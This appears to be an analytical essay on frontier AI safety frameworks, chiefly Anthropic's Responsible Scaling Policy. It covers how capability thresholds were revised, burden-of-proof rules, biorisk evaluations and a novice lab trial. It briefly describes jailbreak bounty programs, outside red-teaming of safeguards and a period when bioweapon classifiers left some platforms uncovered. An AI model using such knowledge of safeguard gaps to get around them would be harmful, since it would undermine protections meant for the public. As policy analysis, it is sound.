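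Kleven and Waseem used tax records from 2006 to 2009 to compare the number of people at each income with the number that a smooth curve would predict. Many more people than predicted reported incomes just below the notches, and fewer reported incomes just above. But most taxpayers in the dominated ranges did not respond to the incentive, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it or couldn't adjust. Kleven and Waseem concluded that without such obstacles the response would be far larger than they observed.

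Car makers are better placed to respond. The US "gas guzzler" tax charges $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing for one rated at 22.5, with further steps for less efficient cars. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that ratings cluster just on the lower-tax side of such steps. A company that knows its car is 0.1 miles per gallon short can make small adjustments to close the gap. Those adjustments cost money but save little fuel, and the tax gives makers no such reason to improve a car in the middle of a step.

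French firms took on many additional legal duties when they reached 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in their number at 50. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. With partly inflexible wages, the loss came to 3.4% of GDP, mostly because productive firms stayed too small and people lost work.

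Part of that pile-up may exist only in what firms report. In *Les seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés*, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found much weaker breaks at the thresholds in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms gave the tax authorities. This is the closest parallel to AI, because a firm that reports its own size can respond to a notch without changing its size.

These studies support the prediction that a large step distorts behaviour near it, and that the distortion appears where adjustment is easiest. They also show that weak bunching is poor evidence of a weak incentive. But their method does not work for frontier models, because it detects bunching by comparing thousands of taxpayers or firms with a smooth curve, and only a handful of companies build these models. Each model also requires a separate judgement, with no equivalent of a tax return or fixed test procedure.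 Unlike a taxpayer, Anthropic did not know the size of the step in its policy and could rewrite the rules that set it.

### Anthropic's undefined upper levels

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It at first promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the previous level, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that capability thresholds don't naturally come in matching groups.

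Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For these levels, the company had therefore promised to stop training or deployment if it lacked safeguards it had not yet described.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite that ended this arrangement, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. By his account, people generally took the upper levels to mean protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps also making the models resistant to those attackers' jailbreaks. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing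 development, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so much that the effect was similar.

The security research supports at least part of this. Anthropic pointed out that the RAND Corporation considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from the national security community. If crossing the threshold meant pausing for several years, the dominated range covered several years of progress.

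Karnofsky reports that the size of the step distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have done the company extreme damage, and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities in question and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

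The upper levels also failed to motivate much preparation, because people have little incentive to prepare for requirements they don't believe they can meet. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting and abstract that staff could only gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

This is the testimony of one insider. He was defending a change he had spent about a year pushing for, so he had a reason to describe the old policy as harmful. But he also admitted to pressure inside his own company, which he had no need to do. No outsider has shown that the pressure changed a decision, although METR saw the internal evidence that Anthropic used to judge Claude Opus 4 below its ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

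In May 2025 Anthropic could not establish whether its model had crossed the biological threshold, but it applied the stronger ASL-3 safeguards anyway. It says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. By February 2026 it had also become hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the next threshold for AI research. Anthropic determined that the model had not, but acknowledged that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

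A small, known step thus led to precautionary activation, while uncertainty near a much larger step led to a finding of "not crossed" and some of the paperwork that a crossing would require. The notch model predicts this pattern, but the pattern is also consistent with Opus 4.6 having been below the threshold. Two cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

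Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after that determination, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pledge not to train or deploy | No general pledge to pause |
| Future safeguards | Escalating ASLs | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
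| Security against state attackers | Part of the company's own commitments | Recommended to the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, with an "affirmative case" on misalignment due at the lower one | One threshold, with safety goals for the company |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months; a public Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more burdensome to apply. Williams and Freund note that the pause pledge had never been unconditional. From version 2.0 on, a clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic has thus moved from strong safeguards that it reserved the right to weaken to a weaker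 starting point that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This lowers the cost of declaring a crossing. When Anthropic meets the AI research threshold, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, assess alignment, improve its internal attempts to find jailbreaks, and report on all of these with outside review. The work is expensive, but the company doesn't have to pause. In the illustration, *F* falls from the cost of a pause to closer to the cost of a large research programme.

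Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay as needed if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if all close competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. The policy therefore imposes its most burdensome requirement in cases where a pause does the company less competitive damage.

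But the same rule creates a new question that Anthropic could judge in its own favour, which is whether a rival is close behind. If it concludes that one is, the commitment for a clear leader no longer applies. Anthropic has to decide this with incomplete information about its rivals.

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic also wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Such loose definitions would have shrunk the step without anyone having to announce it.

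### The thresholds that moved afterwards

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research several times. Before 2026 it had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power in AI training. Version 3.0 of the framework replaced both with one threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

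Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant progress and called the change a clarification. The two readings can give different results, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same computers. In the company's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, so a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

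In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic also decided not to count cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have slowed to 7 points a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 15. AI has more than doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the observed pace has not increased. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might simply continue if other factors went on slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

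The pace must now be double the higher of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. If those rates were 12 and 16 points a year, the threshold would be 32 points a year rather than 24. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration. A model can separately meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

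Version 3.3, released in May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Now a model must be able to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In one respect the threshold became easier to reach, because it now includes potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 required far more.

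Anthropic explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", which is consistent with its earlier remark that many models already met the old wording if read literally. But a model that gives experts substantial help without replacing a top specialist would have reached the old threshold and falls short of the new one, even though its potential for harm hasn't changed. Outsiders can account for this by applying both wordings to the same model and checking whether the result differs.

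Anthropic also made the step smaller shortly before it had to take it, by narrowing a required safeguard. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company exempted itself from protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the relevant biological threat came from large numbers of people misusing a model through a jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect that threat.

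In August 2026 Anthropic's second Risk Report concluded that the AI research threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On a baseline of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year.

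By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, it had already done some of the work that its plan ties to a crossing. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marked as complete, nearly three months early, its goal of matching all of its outside bounty hunters combined at finding jailbreaks.

A company that has already paid much of the cost has less reason to avoid the declaration, so the timing fits the notch model, but it may equally reflect faster progress. The declaration also appeared in a share prospectus, where a misleading statement can expose a company to investor lawsuits, a much larger penalty for under-reporting than anything in a voluntary policy.

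The threshold may change again. A few days before the declaration, Anthropic was considering updating the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Broken promise or honest correction

Critics of version 3.0 object that Anthropic abandoned its promise just as it was about to matter. A promise to stop when safeguards are impossible has no effect until they are impossible, so if a company can withdraw it at that point, the promise never constrained the company. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the loss of unilateral commitments in a list of Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses the list and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

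Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report finding the risk too high but justifying deployment anyway would attract less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They are less troubled than other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

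They defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option because commitments a company won't follow only mislead the people who rely on them.

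Karnofsky adds that a pause would probably not have worked as a warning. A company may become unable to show that a model is safe years before it can show that the model is dangerous, and if it pauses between those points, it may seem to be raising a false alarm. He also prefers to revise the policy early because he thinks a last-minute revision would have encouraged a race to the bottom even more.

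This is a good argument against promising to pause unilaterally in all circumstances, but a weaker one against burdensome commitments in general. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any deployment above a certain capability level. These commitments would have been far less burdensome than a pause, and the company could have kept them whatever its rivals did.

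Supporters and critics agree more about what the policy achieved at ASL-3. Anthropic credits the policy with the classifiers that now screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. To resist jailbreaks, the company had to get many teams to build the filters into its products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on exemptions and persuade partners to run the same protections. He believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

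Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was both, but the ASL-3 security target was less clear because people in the company disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights. It was out of reach if it included those insiders, and achievable but not very ambitious if it didn't. A target can also draw effort away from other work. Karnofsky fears that the focus on protecting weights led the company to neglect many small improvements in general security.

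The Roadmap is meant to keep the forcing effect without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate people well enough, but accepts that this is an open question. A company that aims for achievable targets can also end up setting convenient ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. For example, Anthropic wrote the jailbreak-finding goal, ran the comparison and declared success.

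Companies do sometimes report their own failures. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. The disclosure makes the reports more credible, but it also means that a safeguard triggered by a threshold was incomplete for most of a year. Anyone estimating *F* from the written requirements would have overestimated what the company was doing.

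Anthropic has also slowed down when no threshold required it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and transferred more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei described this as a step towards a higher safety standard, not a response to an incident. At 15 points a year, capability rises by less than 2 points in six weeks. The delay shows that the company will make some sacrifice voluntarily, but it is far shorter than the years that ASL-4 might have required.

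In the same essay, Amodei called for regulators with the power to block both releases and internal training. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. However, Calvin's list includes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a deployment.

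### Checks for judging a threshold

Anyone judging a framework's incentives can start by asking who measures the risk and who bears the cost of the result. At Anthropic, internal experts carry out the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what happens to the model. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. The people who would have to explain a costly delay to investors therefore influence the measurement, the threshold and the response. The arrangement would be stronger if someone else controlled at least one of these.

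It also helps to know who pays the outside testers. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and says they should not get all their revenue from it or similar companies. A reviewer that gets most of its revenue from AI developers could still meet that standard.

Next, compare the dates on which a threshold or its safeguards changed with the dates on which models came close. Anthropic's published change log makes this possible for AI research:

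| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic finds the lower AI research threshold increasingly difficult to rule out |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 replaces it |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 clarifies the new threshold |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 rules out a crossing without observed acceleration |
| 15 July | Date by which METR thinks a crossing plausible |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that the threshold has not been met |
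| 10 November | Anthropic declares it met |

The closeness of these dates doesn't establish a motive. A company learns most about the flaws in a definition when a model approaches it, so honest corrections will also cluster around that time. A judge can ask the company to publish the old wording beside the new, give its reason for the change, and state whether any current model would have crossed the threshold as originally worded. Anthropic keeps earlier versions and gives reasons, but its change log doesn't include that last comparison.

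Outside review is most useful when it doesn't depend on the developer first declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that the public can't assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. The November declaration was based on expected future models, so it is unclear from the text whether the requirement had taken effect. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which makes outside review less dependent on management.

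Voluntary reviews have already been valuable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes they had discussed. Outsiders have less to examine for the November declaration, though. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including the forecasts for future models, and that the company has not disclosed which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

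## Deciding whether a model has crossed

A developer can run dozens of tests on a model and still not know which side of a threshold it is on. Anthropic calls this range of uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of its quick, easy biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high.

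### Why tests rarely settle the matter

One problem is noise. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, so the model raised scores by a factor of 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. (The threshold of 2 described earlier was for a different trial.)

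With a control score of 25%, the threshold of 2.8 times the control score is 70%. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 group's score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points, so the range is 50 to 76%, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score. The threshold falls inside that range, even before allowing for error in the control group's score. Everyone who used Opus 4 also made critical errors, so a higher score may mean that a plan is more complete but not that it would work.

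Weak elicitation mostly lowers scores. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Anthropic takes the best of five attempts on its long virology tasks, but a patient attacker could make many more.

Tests also stop being informative as models improve. The February 2026 report compares models under Anthropic's stronger safeguards with the best of those under its basic ones:

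| Test | Opus 4 or 4.6 (stronger safeguards) | Sonnet 4 or 3.7 (basic safeguards) | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon planning trial | 2.53 times control | 1.70 times control | Line at 2.8 |
| Long virology task | 0.912 | 0.635 | Line at 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 39.7% | Human experts score 22.1% |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Above humans on all four | Below humans on all four | Human baseline |

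Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored nearly twice as high as the experts on the image questions, even though Anthropic considered it well below the threshold. A test that models pass long before they reach the threshold can't show when they cross it, and Anthropic now reports this score only to follow the trend. The other tests still separate the two groups, but they give conflicting results for the stronger one. Opus 4.6 is above the line on the virology task, while Opus 4 is below it in the planning trial.

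The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says in its *Issue Brief* (2025) that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It also notes that every company's threshold depends on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so two companies with the same perfect data could still disagree.

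Testers also have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic finds it hard to infer from the results how much Claude would help someone through a real project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down) matters. A study in a real laboratory would be more informative, but the company has usually released stronger models by the time one is finished.

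### Having to show that a model is below, or above

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof determines whether the developer has to apply safeguards. If the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, it must apply them while there is doubt. If it only has to act once somebody shows that the model is above the threshold, it can carry on without them.

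In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained at the time, for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. Under this rule, a developer can't avoid safeguards by running too few tests, because it has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold.

The two burdens of proof require different tests. A rule-out test is deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is very probably below the threshold, but a model that passes could be on either side. A rule-in test is hard and realistic enough that passing it is good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. A model in the zone of ambiguity has passed the rule-out tests but hasn't passed a convincing rule-in test.

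Suppose a framework treats 95% confidence as proof. A developer that must prove its model is below the threshold needs safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed is above 5%, but if safeguards are required only after a crossing is proven, it needs them only when that probability is above 95%. Between 5% and 95%, whether the developer needs safeguards depends on the burden of proof, so a framework that doesn't specify it leaves most of the hard cases undecided.

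Rule-out tests can be sets of questions that take hours to run, while rule-in evidence may require a laboratory, volunteers and months of work. A model can therefore quickly enter the zone where a crossing is neither ruled out nor confirmed, and stay there for months. In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic first failed to rule out a crossing, it still had "high uncertainty" about whether its best models could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that in April the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. If the notes are right, resolving the doubt took about eleven months and several new models.

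### When to add safeguards without knowing

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed can still estimate how likely it is and what each mistake would cost. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and let *L* be the harm that they would avert if the model has crossed, after subtracting their own cost. If the probability of crossing is *p*, adding safeguards has an expected waste of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving them out has an expected loss of *pL*. The developer should act when the loss is greater than the waste, which is when:

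*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would avert $1 billion of expected harm if the model has crossed (the figures here are invented). Then *C* is $50 million, *L* is $950 million, and the developer should act whenever the probability of crossing exceeds 5%. At exactly 5%, each mistake has an expected cost of $47.5 million.

If the safeguards cost $200 million instead, the required probability rises to 20%. If they cost $50 million but stop only half the harm, it rises to 10%. It therefore makes sense to wait for stronger evidence before applying expensive or partly effective safeguards, which is another reason to develop cheap and effective ones early.

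The answer also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that counted only a tenth of the $1 billion would set *L* at $50 million and wait to apply the safeguards until the probability of a crossing reached 50%. A framework that relies on this reasoning should specify that harm to everyone counts in full.

### How much a test result changes the estimate

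The rule uses the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A test result should change that probability by an amount that depends on how well the test separates models that have crossed from models that haven't. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% estimate, and its test flags 90% of models that have crossed and 30% of models that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed, and the test flags 180 of them along with 240 of the other 800. A flag therefore raises the estimate to 43% (180 of 420), and the absence of a flag lowers it to 3.4% (20 of 580).

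With a cut-off of 5%, the developer adds safeguards after a flag and leaves them out otherwise. Now suppose that models improve until the test flags every model that has crossed and 95% of those that haven't:

| | Informative test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Flags models that have crossed | 90% | 100% |
| Flags models that haven't | 30% | 95% |
| Probability of crossing after a flag | 43% | 21% |
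| Probability of crossing without a flag | 3.4% | 0% |
| Share of models without a flag | 58% | 4% |
| Value of running the test | $9 million | $2 million |

After a flag from the saturated test, the estimate rises only from 20% to 21%. The developer should still add safeguards, but it would have done so anyway. The last row of the table shows how much each test helps. Without any test, the developer adds safeguards to every model and wastes an average of $40 million. Its average loss from both kinds of mistake is $38 million with the saturated test and $31 million with the informative test.

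Weak elicitation makes a reassuring result harder to trust. If poor prompting causes the informative test to flag only 60% of the models that have crossed the threshold, then 80 of the 640 unflagged models (12.5%) have also crossed it. This is well above the 5% cut-off, so the developer should add safeguards even if the test doesn't flag its model.

A second test helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. If two independent tests, each as good as the informative one, both flagged the model, the estimate would rise from 20% to 69%. But if both tests consist of written biology questions, a model may score well on both for the same reason, and the second flag then adds little. This is a good reason to combine question sets with expert red-teaming and trials on people, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

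### Adding safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic began preparing for precautionary activation before it had tested the model involved. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged Sonnet 3.7 to be below the threshold but noticed improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next, most advanced model under ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary and expected them to need several rounds of improvement.

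That next model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, had improved less and stayed under the basic safeguards.

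For Opus 4, Anthropic began using classifiers to screen requests and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons. It also started paying outside hackers to report jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and hired firms to look for such jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access and limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

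Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported this decision. The evaluations are weak evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, since the planning trial's result fell below the line set for it. But to support the decision under Anthropic's policy, they only had to leave the company unable to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

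OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests, ran classifiers and other monitors on all the system's traffic, and set up procedures for acting against users who tried to misuse it.

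In February 2026 OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. The company lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, but couldn't rule out that the model had reached High. It added automated monitoring and reserved some advanced capabilities for users in a trusted-access programme.

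OpenAI applied safeguards when it was in doubt about the model's cyber capability, but not when it was in doubt about the model's long-range autonomy. In the dispute over the model's misalignment safeguards, it argued that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. The difference may be justified, for instance by stronger evidence against autonomy, but a rule with two conditions needs to specify the burden of proof for each. Otherwise a developer can be cautious about one condition and still avoid the safeguards that depend on both.

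### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to find out whether models help novices with laboratory work is a trial in which novices use them there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, with 153 participants over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment, a list of supplies, the goals of the tasks and safety training, but no other instructions.

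The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

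This difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse, but it doesn't show that they had no effect either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase in success rates.

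Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

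If "significant" help means a factor of 3 or more on a typical task, the trial is good evidence that these models didn't help these novices that much. If it means a factor of 2, the trial is inconclusive, because 2 is well inside the interval. A clear answer would require many more participants, easier tasks or more time.

Elicitation was also a problem. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

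The trial also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6, but most of the trial had used Opus 4 and other models from the first half of 2025. The results therefore don't show whether Opus 4.6 would have helped more.

This is almost certainly the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic mentioned six days later, when it said that its evidence remained ambiguous. Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* similarly describes a study in which novices attempt a defined set of tasks. Hong and colleagues name the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders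 and thank Anthropic staff. None of these documents states outright that the two trials are the same. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

In an earlier pilot in 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory protocols and found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. This suggested that tacit knowledge matters less than many experts had assumed. The larger trial supports this for growing cells, which more than half of the control group managed, but not for the whole sequence, which almost nobody finished.

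### Deciding that a model has not crossed

Anthropic has also decided that some models were below a threshold when the evidence was mixed. In February 2026 it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of AI research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher or engineer. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test designer had set the cutoff by judgement, so the 0.013 margin means little by itself, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out a crossing.

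Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better tools, the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought it did. They reported that it couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks, lacked the context to set priorities, and had trouble revising its plans when new information arrived. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

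These are useful observations from people who work with the model every day. But a respondent who put the chance at 40% would have answered no, so all 16 could have thought a crossing fairly likely and still answered no. Under the 5% rule in the example, a 40% chance would be far more than enough to act. Anthropic would have learned much more by asking each person for a probability, which would have taken no longer.

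Anthropic also had evidence that the pace of progress was steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate. In September 2026 it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below its AI research threshold. Less than two months later, it declared the threshold met based on expected future models.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons raises a similar problem. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors, but it judged the model to be below this threshold. Such uplift would look much like a crossing under the wording Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist.

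Whether a model can replace a top specialist is also hard to test. Reviewing Anthropic's later finding on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the company relied mainly on experts who found the model lacking in strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose one qualified expert in five would have found the model good enough to replace a specialist. A panel of three would contain no such expert about half the time, and a panel of nine would contain none 13% of the time.

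Relying on experts is still reasonable, because the automated tests have saturated and no simple test measures strategic judgement. But a finding that rests on a few people's opinions should come with the number of experts, the questions they answered and how much they disagreed. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the model is clearly below the threshold or the experts were divided.

### Why precaution protects better than it persuades

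The precautionary safeguards for Opus 4 seem to have provided real protection. In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available jailbreak that had worked broadly against its classifiers since their launch nine months earlier, but private testers had found some, which took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic also reduced the burden on legitimate users by exempting vetted organisations, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions.

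Precautionary safeguards reduce risk only where they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the size of a gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not cover its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. In the decision rule, a gap like this lowers *L*, the harm that the safeguards avert, so the developer got less protection for its money than it thought.

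Persuading others has been harder. Anthropic originally hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to convince other companies and governments to act. But it acted before it had that evidence, so it could not announce that a model had crossed. The company now says its uncertainty makes a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

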